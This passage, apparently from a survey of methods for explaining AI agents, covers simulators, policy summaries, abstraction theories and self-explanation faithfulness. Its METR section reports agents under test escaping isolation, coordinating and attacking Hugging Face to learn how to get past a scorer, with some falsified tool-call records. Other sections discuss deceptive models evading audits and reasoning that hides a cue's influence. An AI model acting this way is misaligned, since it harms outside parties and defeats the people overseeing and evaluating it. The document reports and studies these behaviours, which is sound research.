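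The idea comes from a psychological theory of how people select causes. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people tend to blame the drink. In similar situations without the drink there would have been no crash, whereas without this particular tree the driver would probably have crashed anyway. Accordingly, AXIS changes one thing in the simulator at a time and checks whether the action in question still occurs. The language model has four queries at its disposal:

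| Query | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| *add* | Puts in another agent with a given start and destination |
| *remove* | Takes an agent out from the beginning |
| *whatif* | Makes an agent carry out a given manoeuvre from a given time |
| *what* | Reports what an agent was doing at a given time |

Language models handle long strings of steering and acceleration values poorly, so the queries use named manoeuvres, such as changing lane or stopping. After each query, a program turns the new simulation into text, including measures of how well the agent did, and the language model drafts an explanation. This repeats for up to ten rounds, but the model can stop sooner. It then writes a final explanation from everything it has received.

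In one test scenario, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down to turn right, and vehicle 0 changes lanes to the left. When a user asks why, the language model removes vehicle 1 from the simulation, and vehicle 0 stays in its lane. The model then forces vehicle 0 to stay in its lane with vehicle 1 present, which makes the drive less safe and less efficient. The final explanation is that vehicle 1's lane change blocked the way. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 gave the opposite cause, saying that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space.

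Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten simulated driving scenarios with up to five vehicles and up to three questions each. In five scenarios all the vehicles drove sensibly, in two another vehicle behaved irrationally, and in three something hid a vehicle from view. They ran AXIS with five language models and compared its explanations with those each model gave from the scene alone. Claude 3.5, a language model that wrote none of the explanations, scored each one from 1 to 5 for agreement with an expert's account of the causes. It also used the explanations to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. In the table, the second figure in each pair is for AXIS.

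| Language model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness improved for every model and goal prediction improved for four of the five, but prediction of the next action got worse for three. Without an explanation, Claude predicted 56% of goals and 53% of next actions, so some of the explanations didn't help. Gyevnár and colleagues suspect that the longer explanations from o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned so many causes that the relevant one was harder to pick out.

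These gains are weaker evidence than they look. The percentages are consistent with 22 questions per model, which would make a rise from 59% to 73% a difference of three answers. The AXIS figures also use the explanation from whichever round Claude scored highest for correctness and preference, whereas a user would receive the last one. No people took part, and Claude often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which human readers may well not want.

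AXIS did worst in scenarios with irrational or hidden vehicles. The language models mostly ignored the irrational driving and never tried a query in which a vehicle broke the rules. When vehicles were hidden, the models either missed the hidden cause or treated every other vehicle as hidden, although the prompt said that some vehicles might be out of sight. As with the rescue robots, the explanations tended to describe what a sensible agent would do. A simulator can correct this only if the language model sends the right query and the simulated agents react as the real ones would.

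### Summarising a whole policy

A site manager may want to know how a robot behaves in general, not why it made one move. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) summarizes an agent's general behavior from a log of many runs. The researchers recorded 50 episodes for each of seven agents in small grid worlds with doors, keys, lava and moving obstacles. A rule-based program described every observation and action in words, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a summary from the descriptions.

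In this method, the language model has to find the patterns as well as put them into words. It uses no tree or graph, so there is no separate surrogate whose fidelity one could measure. Because the wording also varies from one attempt to the next, Admoni and colleagues generated ten summaries of each agent and converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They kept the summary that was fifth closest to the average, because the closest tended to be too general and the furthest too specific.

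One agent could see only the nine squares around it. Its summary describes an agent that keeps going until it meets an obstacle and then turns, as if following the right-hand wall. Another agent chose its actions at random, and its summary describes unstructured behaviour, such as opening and closing doors for no reason. This is encouraging because the model's summary could easily have included a strategy that the agent didn't have.

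Six graduate students who work on such agents watched two-minute videos and wrote their own summaries. On average, the generated summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students accepted 82% of the points in the generated summaries, with half marks for partial matches. All the students who assessed the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path" rejected it. A video can show an agent avoiding walls, but not whether it checks for them. The students had also seen much less behaviour than GPT-4 Turbo had, so a point they rejected could still be true. The scores therefore measure agreement with experts, which is close to accuracy but not the same.

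Admoni and colleagues then compared the written summaries with videos of selected moments from the agents' runs, in a study with 192 people. Most participants (75.5%) thought the written summary was better for understanding an agent's overall behaviour. But when they had to choose which of three short clips showed the agent in a summary, those given text did no better than those given video. For the short-sighted agent, those given text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate. One participant wrote of the text, "I identified many strategies and code that the agent is using", although GPT-4 Turbo had not been given any of the agent's code.

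A later version of the method, described in *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), summarises in stages to handle longer tasks and merges several candidate summaries into one. Merging should remove claims that appear in only one candidate, but not errors that the language model makes every time. In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni (2026) warns that the more abstract and fluent summaries become, the harder it is to tell whether they match what the agent does.

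### Inferring a motive from transcripts

The logs of language-model agents are already mostly in words and often include the agents' written reasoning, so it is tempting to summarise them as a motive. A prominent example is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

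METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want information on how the automated scorer worked. This differs from the obvious guess that they wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning.

The best evidence that the agents weren't stealing the answers is that they already had them. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a particular piece of data, and within hours the agents had worked out how to produce it for any task. They were also unlikely to be looking for legitimate solutions, since many had concluded, often correctly, that the permitted method couldn't solve their tasks.

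In their reasoning and messages, the agents treated the scorer as the remaining obstacle. They had read a paper about the test and expected the scorer to check how each agent got the data. The attack grew out of joint projects to get around that check. METR also reports that activity dropped when the attack found nothing useful about the scorer, but many of the agents' runs ended around the same time, so the drop proves little.

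The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the data it already had. Someone inferring the motive from the test's real rules would find the attack pointless. It makes sense only given what the agents mistakenly expected, which the investigators learned from the transcripts.

The 700 agents may not all have had the same motive. METR found that agents joined partly because they were generally inclined to help the others, and many were responding to requests. The goal of learning about the scorer explains why the project existed better than it explains why any particular agent took part. The agents' written reasoning may also leave out something that influenced them.

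The transcripts were far too long for the investigators to read in full, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also ran about 5% of the attackers. METR found that these assistants often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make the attackers' reasons look better than they were. About 7% of the transcripts also contained some falsified records of tool calls, although the ones METR found were small and obvious tests.

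An experiment could have tested the proposed motive. If the agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked, telling them should make them lose interest in Hugging Face. But METR had no access to the model behind about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident.

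## Choosing the level of detail

METR reduced the attack on Hugging Face to a single motive, but its investigators could have used the same records to describe each joint project or each tool call. Readers need different amounts of detail, but they all need to know whether a conclusion from the short account also holds in the long one. One can prove that it does if the agent's actions have known conditions and effects.

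### Translating between levels

*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) describes the same agent in two *action theories*, one coarse and one detailed. An action theory is a set of logical statements about what is true at the start, when each action is possible and what each action changes. Both theories use the situation calculus, a logic in which a *situation* is a history of actions starting from an initial situation, $S_0$.

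A *refinement mapping*, $m$, translates the coarse theory into the detailed one. It turns each high-level fact into a low-level condition and each high-level action into a program of low-level actions, which can leave some choices open.

Suppose that the engineer robot is in room (1, 0), the medic is in room (2, 1), and there is a victim under some rubble in room (3, 0). Here is an invented episode at three levels:

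| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Moves | The engineer moves east, moves east again and removes the rubble. The medic moves east, moves north and rescues the victim. |
| Tasks | The engineer clears room (3, 0). The medic evacuates room (3, 0). |
| Outcome | The team saves the trapped victim in room (3, 0). |

To get from tasks to moves, the mapping translates "clear room $r$" as "the engineer makes any series of moves that ends in $r$, then removes the rubble". It translates "evacuate room $r$" in the same way for the medic, and the fact "room $r$ is evacuated" as "the medic has rescued the victim in $r$". Another mapping gets from the outcome to the tasks:

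$$m'(\mathit{save}(r)) = \mathit{clear}(r)\,;\,\mathit{evacuate}(r),$$

where the semicolon means "and then".

### Sound and complete abstraction

A *model* of a theory is one complete way things could be in which all the theory's statements are true. If a theory doesn't specify whether a parcel is urgent, the parcel is urgent in some of its models and not in others. A high-level model $M_h$ and a low-level model $M_l$ are *bisimilar* under the mapping, written $M_h \sim_m M_l$, if they agree on every high-level fact at the start and after any number of high-level actions, and each such action is possible in $M_h$ exactly when its program can run in $M_l$.

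The coarse theory $\mathcal{D}_h$ is a *sound abstraction* of the detailed theory $\mathcal{D}_l$ if every model of $\mathcal{D}_l$ has a bisimilar model of $\mathcal{D}_h$:

$$\forall M_l \models \mathcal{D}_l \;\; \exists M_h \models \mathcal{D}_h : \; M_h \sim_m M_l.$$

It is a *complete abstraction* if the reverse holds:

$$\forall M_h \models \mathcal{D}_h \;\; \exists M_l \models \mathcal{D}_l : \; M_h \sim_m M_l.$$

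In other words, a sound abstraction allows for everything that could happen in the detailed theory, while a complete one allows for nothing else. Each property supports two kinds of inference:

| Abstraction | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | the coarse theory implies that a plan works | the detailed theory implies that some way of carrying it out works |
| Sound | the coarse theory rules a plan out | the detailed theory rules it out |
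| Complete | the detailed theory implies that a plan works | the coarse theory implies that it works |
| Complete | the coarse theory leaves a plan open | the detailed theory leaves it open |

In symbols, the top row is

$$\mathcal{D}_h \models \mathit{Executable}(do(\vec\alpha,S_0)) \wedge \phi[do(\vec\alpha,S_0)] \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{D}_l \models \exists s\,\big(Do(m(\vec\alpha),S_0,s) \wedge m(\phi)[s]\big).$$

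Here $\vec\alpha$ is a sequence of high-level actions, $do(\vec\alpha,S_0)$ is the situation after them, and $\phi$ is the result they should achieve. $Do(m(\vec\alpha),S_0,s)$ means that the translated program can lead from $S_0$ to $s$. ($\mathcal{D}_l$ also has to include the rules of the programming language.)

In the rescue episode, for example, the task theory predicts that the engineer can clear room (3, 0) and the medic can then evacuate it. If the theory is sound, some series of moves must achieve this. Such a series exists because rubble doesn't block movement, so the engineer can reach the room from anywhere and remove the rubble, and the medic can then reach the victim. The six actions in the table are one such series.

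Now suppose the engineer's battery is too low for two moves. The task theory leaves out the battery, so it still implies that the engineer can clear the room, and it is no longer sound. To fix this, we can add a fact such as "room $r$ is in range", which the mapping can translate into a condition on the battery. The theory doesn't need the exact charge.

Adding a detail can also break soundness. Suppose the site manager asks for the task theory to include which rooms the robots have explored. The engineer can reach room (3, 0) by going straight east or by a detour to the south, and it explores different rooms on each route. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that, in a sound abstraction, every way of carrying out a high-level action has the same effect on the high-level facts. The theory therefore has to leave out the explored rooms or specify the engineer's route.

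In their example, a driver has to take a shipment from a warehouse to a café, by route A and then either route B or route C. Priority shipments can't use route B. The detailed theory states that this is an express shipment, which makes it a priority, but the coarse theory doesn't specify its priority. Both theories imply that A followed by C works. The coarse theory also leaves open A followed by B, which the detailed theory rules out, so the coarse theory is sound but incomplete. A manager given such a theory can trust "this will work" and "this can't happen", but not "this might happen".

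Banihashemi and colleagues show how to prove soundness without comparing models one by one. The coarse theory is sound if and only if three things hold in the detailed theory: the translated starting facts are true, each high-level action is possible exactly when its program can run, and each program has the effects that the coarse theory gives it. The ones about actions and effects must hold after any sequence of high-level actions.

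The proof covers what an agent can do, which isn't the same as what it will do. Robots running Search and Rescue have the same available actions, so the same task theory is sound for both. To rule out an engineer that stops for rubble in the middle of a search, one would have to add the policy, for instance by making "clear" possible only after the robots have explored every room. With hand-written robots, that is easy to do. If a neural network chooses the moves, nobody has a detailed theory of its choices to begin with. (*Causal abstraction* applies a related idea to neural networks themselves.)

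### From a log to a high-level account

Explaining a run requires translating the other way, from low-level actions to high-level ones, and soundness doesn't guarantee that only one translation fits. In an example from Banihashemi and colleagues, the high-level actions are A, which can be carried out by doing C or D, and B, which can be carried out by doing D or E. If the log contains D, the agent could have done either A or B, even if we know everything about the world.

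They give three conditions that prevent this. A sequence of low-level actions that completes one high-level action must never also complete or partly complete another. Once a high-level action is complete, no further low-level action can belong to it. Every high-level action must include at least one low-level action.

The engineer's move east from room (1, 0) breaks these conditions if "explore room (2, 0)" simply means going there, because the same move could be the start of "clear room (3, 0)". If exploring a room ends with a scan instead, a log of completed actions has only one high-level interpretation, although the move alone still doesn't show which action the engineer has started.

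These guarantees require someone to write two theories and a mapping. Researchers have also developed the four methods below for choosing a level of detail to suit a particular purpose or reader, but these methods don't by themselves guarantee that the levels are consistent.

### Abstractions written to order

*Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* tests how well GPT-4o writes less detailed descriptions when told which details to ignore, such as the differences between kinds of transport and accommodation. The descriptions are in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems that specifies the conditions and effects of each action.

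The researchers wrote 35 new problems, so that GPT-4o couldn't have seen them in training, and ran each five times. Human experts then scored how many of the required changes GPT-4o had made correctly. These are the averages over the problems of each type:

| Type of abstraction | Example | Problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a detail | Leave out a hotel room's view | 10 | 99.7% |
| Merging alternatives | "Book hotel" and "book Airbnb" become "book accommodation" | 8 | 97% |
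| Merging a sequence | "Enter username" and "enter password" become "log in" | 11 | 80% |
| Merging alternative sequences | Booking a hall and lecturing there, or installing software and lecturing online, become "teach workshop" | 6 | 61% |

GPT-4o received a worked example for every type of simplification except dropping a detail, which it could do without one. It averaged 91% on merging alternatives without a worked example. Scores for merging sequences ranged from 48% on a car-manufacturing problem to 100% on a delivery-robot problem. Scores on two rescue-robot problems were about 90% and 98%.

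GPT-4o was better at merging actions than at merging the facts that go with them. For example, a model that combines two login steps should also replace "username accepted" and "password accepted" with the single fact "logged in". With sequences, GPT-4o often kept more facts than necessary. In the hardest problems, it often wrote conditions containing "or", despite an explicit instruction not to. It sometimes simplified too much, merging a delivery robot's steps into one "pick up and deliver" action when the experts expected two, and turning the design of a wireframe (a sketch of a program's layout) into a generic "task". The researchers suggest explicitly asking for the two delivery stages to fix the first of these errors.

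GPT-4o also gave reasons for its choices, but the reasons sometimes didn't match the abstraction it wrote. A user who read only the reasons could therefore be wrong about what the abstraction leaves out.

A program called VAL checked GPT-4o's abstractions for syntax errors, and a planner called Fast Downward tried to find a plan for each. The experts compared them with sound abstractions that a person had written. These checks don't prove that GPT-4o's abstractions are sound. A plan that solves the coarse problem may be impossible to carry out in detail. GPT-4o wasn't asked for a refinement mapping, so there was none to translate the plan into detailed actions.

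The paper outlines a way to add the missing guarantee. A person would state the purpose formally, as constraints on the mapping, and a program would check whether some mapping satisfies them and makes the abstraction sound and complete. This should be feasible for these problems because they have a finite number of objects and a fully specified starting state. Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, would probably make fewer mistakes, but their abstractions would need the same check.

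### Narratives for different readers

*A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) matches the level of detail to the reader's role. The program of a BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent explicitly represents what the agent takes to be true, what it is trying to achieve and which plans it is carrying out.

Their example is a household robot that fetches beer for its owner, up to a daily limit. One day the owner asks for too many. The narratives look roughly like this:

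| Reader | Narrative |
|---|---|
| User | The robot receives a request for a beer, finds that it would break the daily limit, and refuses. |
| Designer | The robot adopts the goal that its owner has a beer. No plan applies, so it handles the failure with its "too much beer" plan and informs the owner. |
| Developer | Twelve entries cover the reasoning cycle, the choice of plan, the function that assembles the apology and the sending of the message. |

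A program builds each narrative from the one below it, starting with the agent's log. It explains an event by picking out the earlier events at the same level that caused it. A user who asks why the robot refused therefore learns about the limit, but not about plans or functions.

Yan and colleagues require explanations at different levels to be consistent. If one event explains another in the designer's narrative, the log events behind the explanation must also explain the log events behind the result. Let $\rho(e)$ be the events that explain $e$, and $b(e)$ the lower-level events from which $e$ is built. With subscript 1 for the designer's level and 0 for the developer's, the requirement is

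$$e'_1 \in \rho(e_1),\;\; e'_0 \in b(e'_1),\;\; e_0 \in b(e_1) \;\Rightarrow\; e'_0 \in \rho(e_0).$$

Whoever writes the explanation rules has to meet this condition, and the prototype may not. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in a short summary under the same title. The developer's version explains an event by the closest goal with the same intention, while the designer's version explains an action by the intention itself. Under a literal reading of these rules, the log entry for the new intention should appear in the developer's explanation of the action, but it doesn't.

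The beer example contains a more obvious conflict. The developer's narrative ends with the goal being removed "because the goal is achieved", although the owner has no beer and the designer's narrative records a failure. Presumably, a goal counts as achieved in the programming language once the plan for handling its failure has finished. Each narrative may be correct in its own terms, but a designer who checks the log could easily conclude that the robot delivered the beer.

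The prototype produces only the developer's and designer's narratives. User narratives need extra information about the system's purpose, which Yan and colleagues leave to future work. They also suggest extending the method to language-model agents, which would be harder because those agents' logs don't usually list goals and intentions separately. Someone would have to infer them before building the narrative.

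### Simplifying the model for one user

Two people in the same role may still differ in how much reasoning they can follow. In *Explain It as Simple as Possible, but No Simpler*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025) call the difference between the system's ability to reason and the user's an *inferential gap*. To close it, they simplify the agent's model of its task through a series of transformations, then explain the decision using the simplified model. Their framework can apply to any decision-making, but they develop it for planning problems in which actions have uncertain results. They evaluate the explanations in synthetic experiments and user studies.

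For instance, suppose a robot takes a long route because there is a small chance of getting stuck in a short corridor. Comparing the routes properly means weighing many possible outcomes. If the corridor is closed in the simplified model, the user can see at once why the robot went the long way. But the user might also wrongly conclude that the robot can never use the corridor. The simplification isn't sound, because it rules out something the detailed model allows. Whether an explanation remains consistent with the original model depends on which transformations produced it and what the user goes on to ask.

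### Sorting a language-model agent's steps

Language-model agents don't have a fixed list of high-level actions with known conditions and effects. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes ActOnomy, a shared vocabulary for the agents' steps. It has 10 actions, such as planning, reasoning and executing, divided into 46 subactions and then 120 leaf categories. For example, "executing" includes "terminating", which includes ending a run by submitting the work.

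Gao and colleagues built the vocabulary from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in 20 research papers. They used a language model to suggest a category for each description, and six of the researchers reviewed the suggestions. The vocabulary is therefore based on how researchers describe their agents. Researchers may write that an agent "reflects" because they designed it to, whether or not it does so in practice.

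An automated tool applies the categories to an agent's log and attaches the quotation that supports each label. Gao and colleagues measured agreement on these labels with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance:

| Level | Two people | A person and each of three models | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.81 | 0.66–0.79 | 0.76 |
| Subaction | 0.44 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.71 |
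| Leaf | 0.27 | 0.27–0.33 | 0.65 |

The two people labelled 90 quotations and gave the same leaf category to only 30% of them. At that level, three language models agreed with one another much more than the people agreed with each other or with the models. The models may share labelling habits that people don't, so their agreement is weak evidence that the labels are right. Their agreement was also measured only on passages that all three had picked out. Earlier, two of the researchers had reached agreement scores of 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for subactions on 20 sentences from papers, so the categories seem harder to apply to raw logs than to researchers' descriptions.

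The broad categories are reliable enough to compare agents, but the results depend on which runs are compared. Across 100 runs each of SWE-Agent and HyperAgent, which both repair software, "executing" made up 29.5% of SWE-Agent's labels and 17.3% of HyperAgent's, while "reasoning" made up 15.7% of SWE-Agent's and 24.0% of HyperAgent's. None of the sampled HyperAgent issues appears on its list of solved issues, so some of the difference may come from studying HyperAgent only on problems it failed to solve.

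The leaf categories revealed a possible pattern of failure. In one run, SWE-Agent changed some code in Django, a tool for building websites. It noted that testing the change would be sensible but that it couldn't run a Django server, then submitted the change anyway. Gao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 32 more runs and found it in four of the 16 failures and one of the 16 successes. A difference of three runs could easily be due to chance. They also found that "reflecting" made up 9.5% of labels in the last three turns of failed runs, compared with 2.8% in successful ones. The difference is statistically significant, but it doesn't establish that reflection causes failure, since a stuck agent has more to reflect on.

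Counts at the three levels always add up because every leaf belongs to one subaction and every subaction to one action. This consistency is much weaker than soundness. The categories have no conditions or effects, so a reader can't infer from "executing" what the agent did, whether it worked or what it could do next. The submission pattern also depends on leaf labels, where people agreed least, so anyone who wants to act on the pattern should read the quotations behind the labels.

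## Asking the system to explain itself

All the explanations so far came from outside the agent. A person can also ask a language-model agent why it did something, and it will reply in fluent prose. This reply, called a *self-explanation*, requires no surrogate model, simulator or set of categories. But the agent produces it in the same way as any other text, so it may report how the agent chose its action, or it may only give the kind of reason that people usually give for such an action.

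Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. This *chain of thought* is in principle a more promising source of self-explanation, because the action comes after the reasoning and could depend on it.

### A model that keeps track of its user

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, argue that explanation should be a conversation. In *agentic interpretability*, as they call it, the language model offers help without waiting for the right question, and the explanation develops over several turns. The language model also keeps a *mental model* of what the user knows, wants and misunderstands. This can be a separate, organised record or just the earlier turns of the conversation, where the user may have mentioned, for example, knowing nothing about gravitational waves.

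One of the paper's examples is chess. Other researchers have already found concepts in AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. A conversational version could detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, set puzzles at that level, and answer questions along the way. All the paper's examples are hypothetical, and it proposes a research programme without testing it.

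Kim and colleagues contrast this with *inspective* methods, which examine the network's internal parts. An inspective method usually produces something that several people can study and debate, such as a list of rules or a diagram of a mechanism, whereas a conversation goes differently with each user. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could write a summary at the end, although this would be another self-explanation. Conversations are also hard to evaluate, because the user's replies are part of the method and vary from person to person.

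They concede that agentic interpretability gives up completeness. A conversation covers only what the user and the model bring up, and a deceptive model could steer it away from the behaviour that matters most. For high-stakes safety work, such as auditing a model for hidden goals, they think inspective methods may be a better fit. They see a possible use even there if researchers question a model while altering its activations, because a deceptive model would have to keep its false story consistent with what the alterations revealed.

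The proposal covers how the model would learn about the user in much more detail than how it would learn about itself. When a reader asked about this in an online discussion, one of the proposers pointed to cognitive science research on how colleagues, or teachers and students, come to understand each other. The reader replied that the question had been how the AI gets a good model of *itself*, and was still unsure whether there was any straightforward way to do that. The reader's question is more basic, because a model that understands the user perfectly can still give a false explanation of itself.

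### The counterfactual test

Since people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, researchers check what it predicts. In the *counterfactual test*, an explanation of one answer is good if it helps a reader predict the model's answers to changed inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets the test out in two phases. Let $x$ be the original input, $y$ the model's answer, $e$ the explanation and $x_{\text{cf}}$ the changed input. A predictor $P$, which can be a person or another language model, guesses the answer to the changed input without the explanation and then with it:

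$$\hat y^{(1)}_{\text{cf}} = P(x, y, x_{\text{cf}}), \qquad \hat y^{(2)}_{\text{cf}} = P(x, y, e, x_{\text{cf}}).$$

The researchers then run the model on $x_{\text{cf}}$ to see which guesses were right. If the second guess is right more often over many cases, the explanations carried some information about the model.

An explanation can pass the test even if the behaviour it describes is bad. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose stated rule is to refuse a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". That is a poor rule, but if the model follows it, the explanation is excellent because it shows which harmless requests the model will refuse and which harmful ones it will accept.

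*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, to explain an animation program. The program contains a function with two parameters, `max` and `min`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so with the values 10 and 2 it returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated this range in 26 of 30 responses, for instance as 2 to 9.

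There are at least two possible explanations. Gemma may have gone by the parameters' names and not by the arithmetic, or it may be unable to follow the arithmetic. Someone who believes the first will predict that the error disappears if the parameters are called `a` and `b`. Someone who believes the second will predict that it stays. With the new names, Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 responses, so the first explanation passes and the second fails. (An investigating agent wrote this explanation, not Gemma, but the test is the same whoever the author is.)

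The 30 responses are needed because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticizes tests of faithfulness because they tend to treat a single run as decisive. It adds that asking for an explanation can make a model perform worse, and the explained answer then differs somewhat from the one the user would otherwise have received.

Passing the test, like scoring high on fidelity, doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. But the test is more demanding than most measurements of fidelity, because it uses changed inputs chosen to distinguish one explanation from another.

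### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

The simplest way to change an input is to remove a cue. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, took questions with two possible answers and inserted a cue, such as the user's own opinion or a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer. If the model's answer changes when the cue is removed, the cue caused the change. A second language model, the *monitor*, then reads the reasoning the first model wrote with the cue present and predicts what that model would have answered without the cue.

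On problems about whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor caught only 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In the rest, the model's reasoning contained too little evidence of the cue's influence for the monitor to detect it.

Hase and Potts then trained the model to write reasoning that let the monitor predict correctly. When the reasoning failed to do this, the model rewrote it to state the cue's influence, and they trained the model on the rewritten version. The monitor now caught 87% of the cases and raised a false alarm in fewer than 3% of cases where the cue had made no difference. The low false alarm rate matters because a model could otherwise score well by always saying that the cue had influenced it.

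In one example, a user asks whether it was a big deal that a woman ate a donut her husband was saving, and adds that they think the answer is no. The model answers "no" when the prompt includes that opinion and "yes" when it doesn't. In its reasoning before training, the model called the act minor and did not take the opinion into account. After training, it argued for "yes", stated that it would adjust its response to the user's perspective, and then answered "no". The model defers to the user as much as before, but readers can now see this in its reasoning.

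Instructions were less effective than training. Hase and Potts tried asking another model, Qwen3-235B, to reason exhaustively, giving it a definition of faithfulness, and describing the test to it. Describing the test helped, but even with the best instruction, a monitor reading the model's reasoning did much worse than one reading the trained model's reasoning. Increasing gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort made little difference.

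The training also generalised less well than the 87% suggests, because it helped less with cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment in the prompt that marks it as incorrect. Hase and Potts scored the monitor by the geometric mean of the share of influenced cases it caught and the share of uninfluenced cases it cleared. Training Qwen3-235B raised this score from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

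For more general changes to the input, such as a related question about different things, accuracy on the sentence problems rose by about 2 points. In two of the four sets of questions, the gain came from the model answering more consistently, not from its reasoning. Hase and Potts deliberately made this second test harder by keeping only questions on which the monitor disagreed with the model about the right answer. Even so, the model seems to have learned mostly to mention cues.

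Karvonen and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. In models that write a chain of thought, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even with the reasoning visible.

### Predicting a model from its own explanations

The evidence is more favourable if an explanation only has to help on average. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on seven sets of yes-or-no questions. In one set, the model decides from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease. The changed input is another profile from the same data that differs in at most two features, such as age or cholesterol. The study used 7,000 pairs, with five other language models as predictors.

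A predictor that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them (invented figures), the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, and the NSG is 30%.

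Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with an NSG of 11% to 37% and a gain in accuracy of about 4 to 11 points. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the predictors' mistakes. Fewer than half of the remaining mistakes were unavoidable because the models don't always give the same answer. Qwen3-32B had an NSG of 36%, while a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored 78%.

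But between 5% and 15% of explanations were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". Anyone who believed this would expect it to continue again when the men and women were exchanged. Instead it swerved, so the men died in both versions. Moral dilemmas had the lowest NSG of the seven sets, at 6%, and questions about diabetes had the highest, at 43%.

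An explanation might also help simply because it is sensible, whoever wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer:

| Family of the model explained | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
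| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that a model's own explanations helped predictors more than other models' explanations did in every model family, and they take this as evidence of self-knowledge. The differences are statistically significant, but explanations from capable models with no special knowledge of the one they were explaining still provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit.

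Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that self-explanations also helped people predict a model's answers. They showed participants a yes-or-no question and the answer of a "robot", which was really GPT-4. The participants predicted the robot's answer to a follow-up question, first without and then with its explanation. Each of the 50 questions had seven follow-ups that altered it in different ways, for instance by changing "all" to "some". The explanations also improved the predictions of language models that did the same task.

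For the language models, accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points with a weaker predictor and 15 with a stronger one, which did better to begin with. These gains may be inflated, because the predictors could decline to guess and part of the improvement may come from guessing more often. On one kind of follow-up, the weaker predictor was right only 41% of the time without an explanation, which is worse than chance. GPT-4 and the other models sometimes wrote the explanation before the answer and sometimes after it, and the order made no clear difference. This counts slightly against the idea that reasoning written beforehand is more revealing.

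### Training a model to report on itself

If models don't describe themselves well, one remedy is to train them on the results of experiments. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with three kinds of question: what a given pattern in a model's activations responds to, how replacing certain activations changes the output, and how removing a hint from the prompt changes the answer. They ran the experiments on one model, the target, to get the correct answers, then trained other models and a copy of the target to give those answers in words.

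The table shows how often each explainer was exactly right about Qwen3-8B, both on whether its output would change and on what it would become:

| Explainer | Replacing activations | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54% | 58% |
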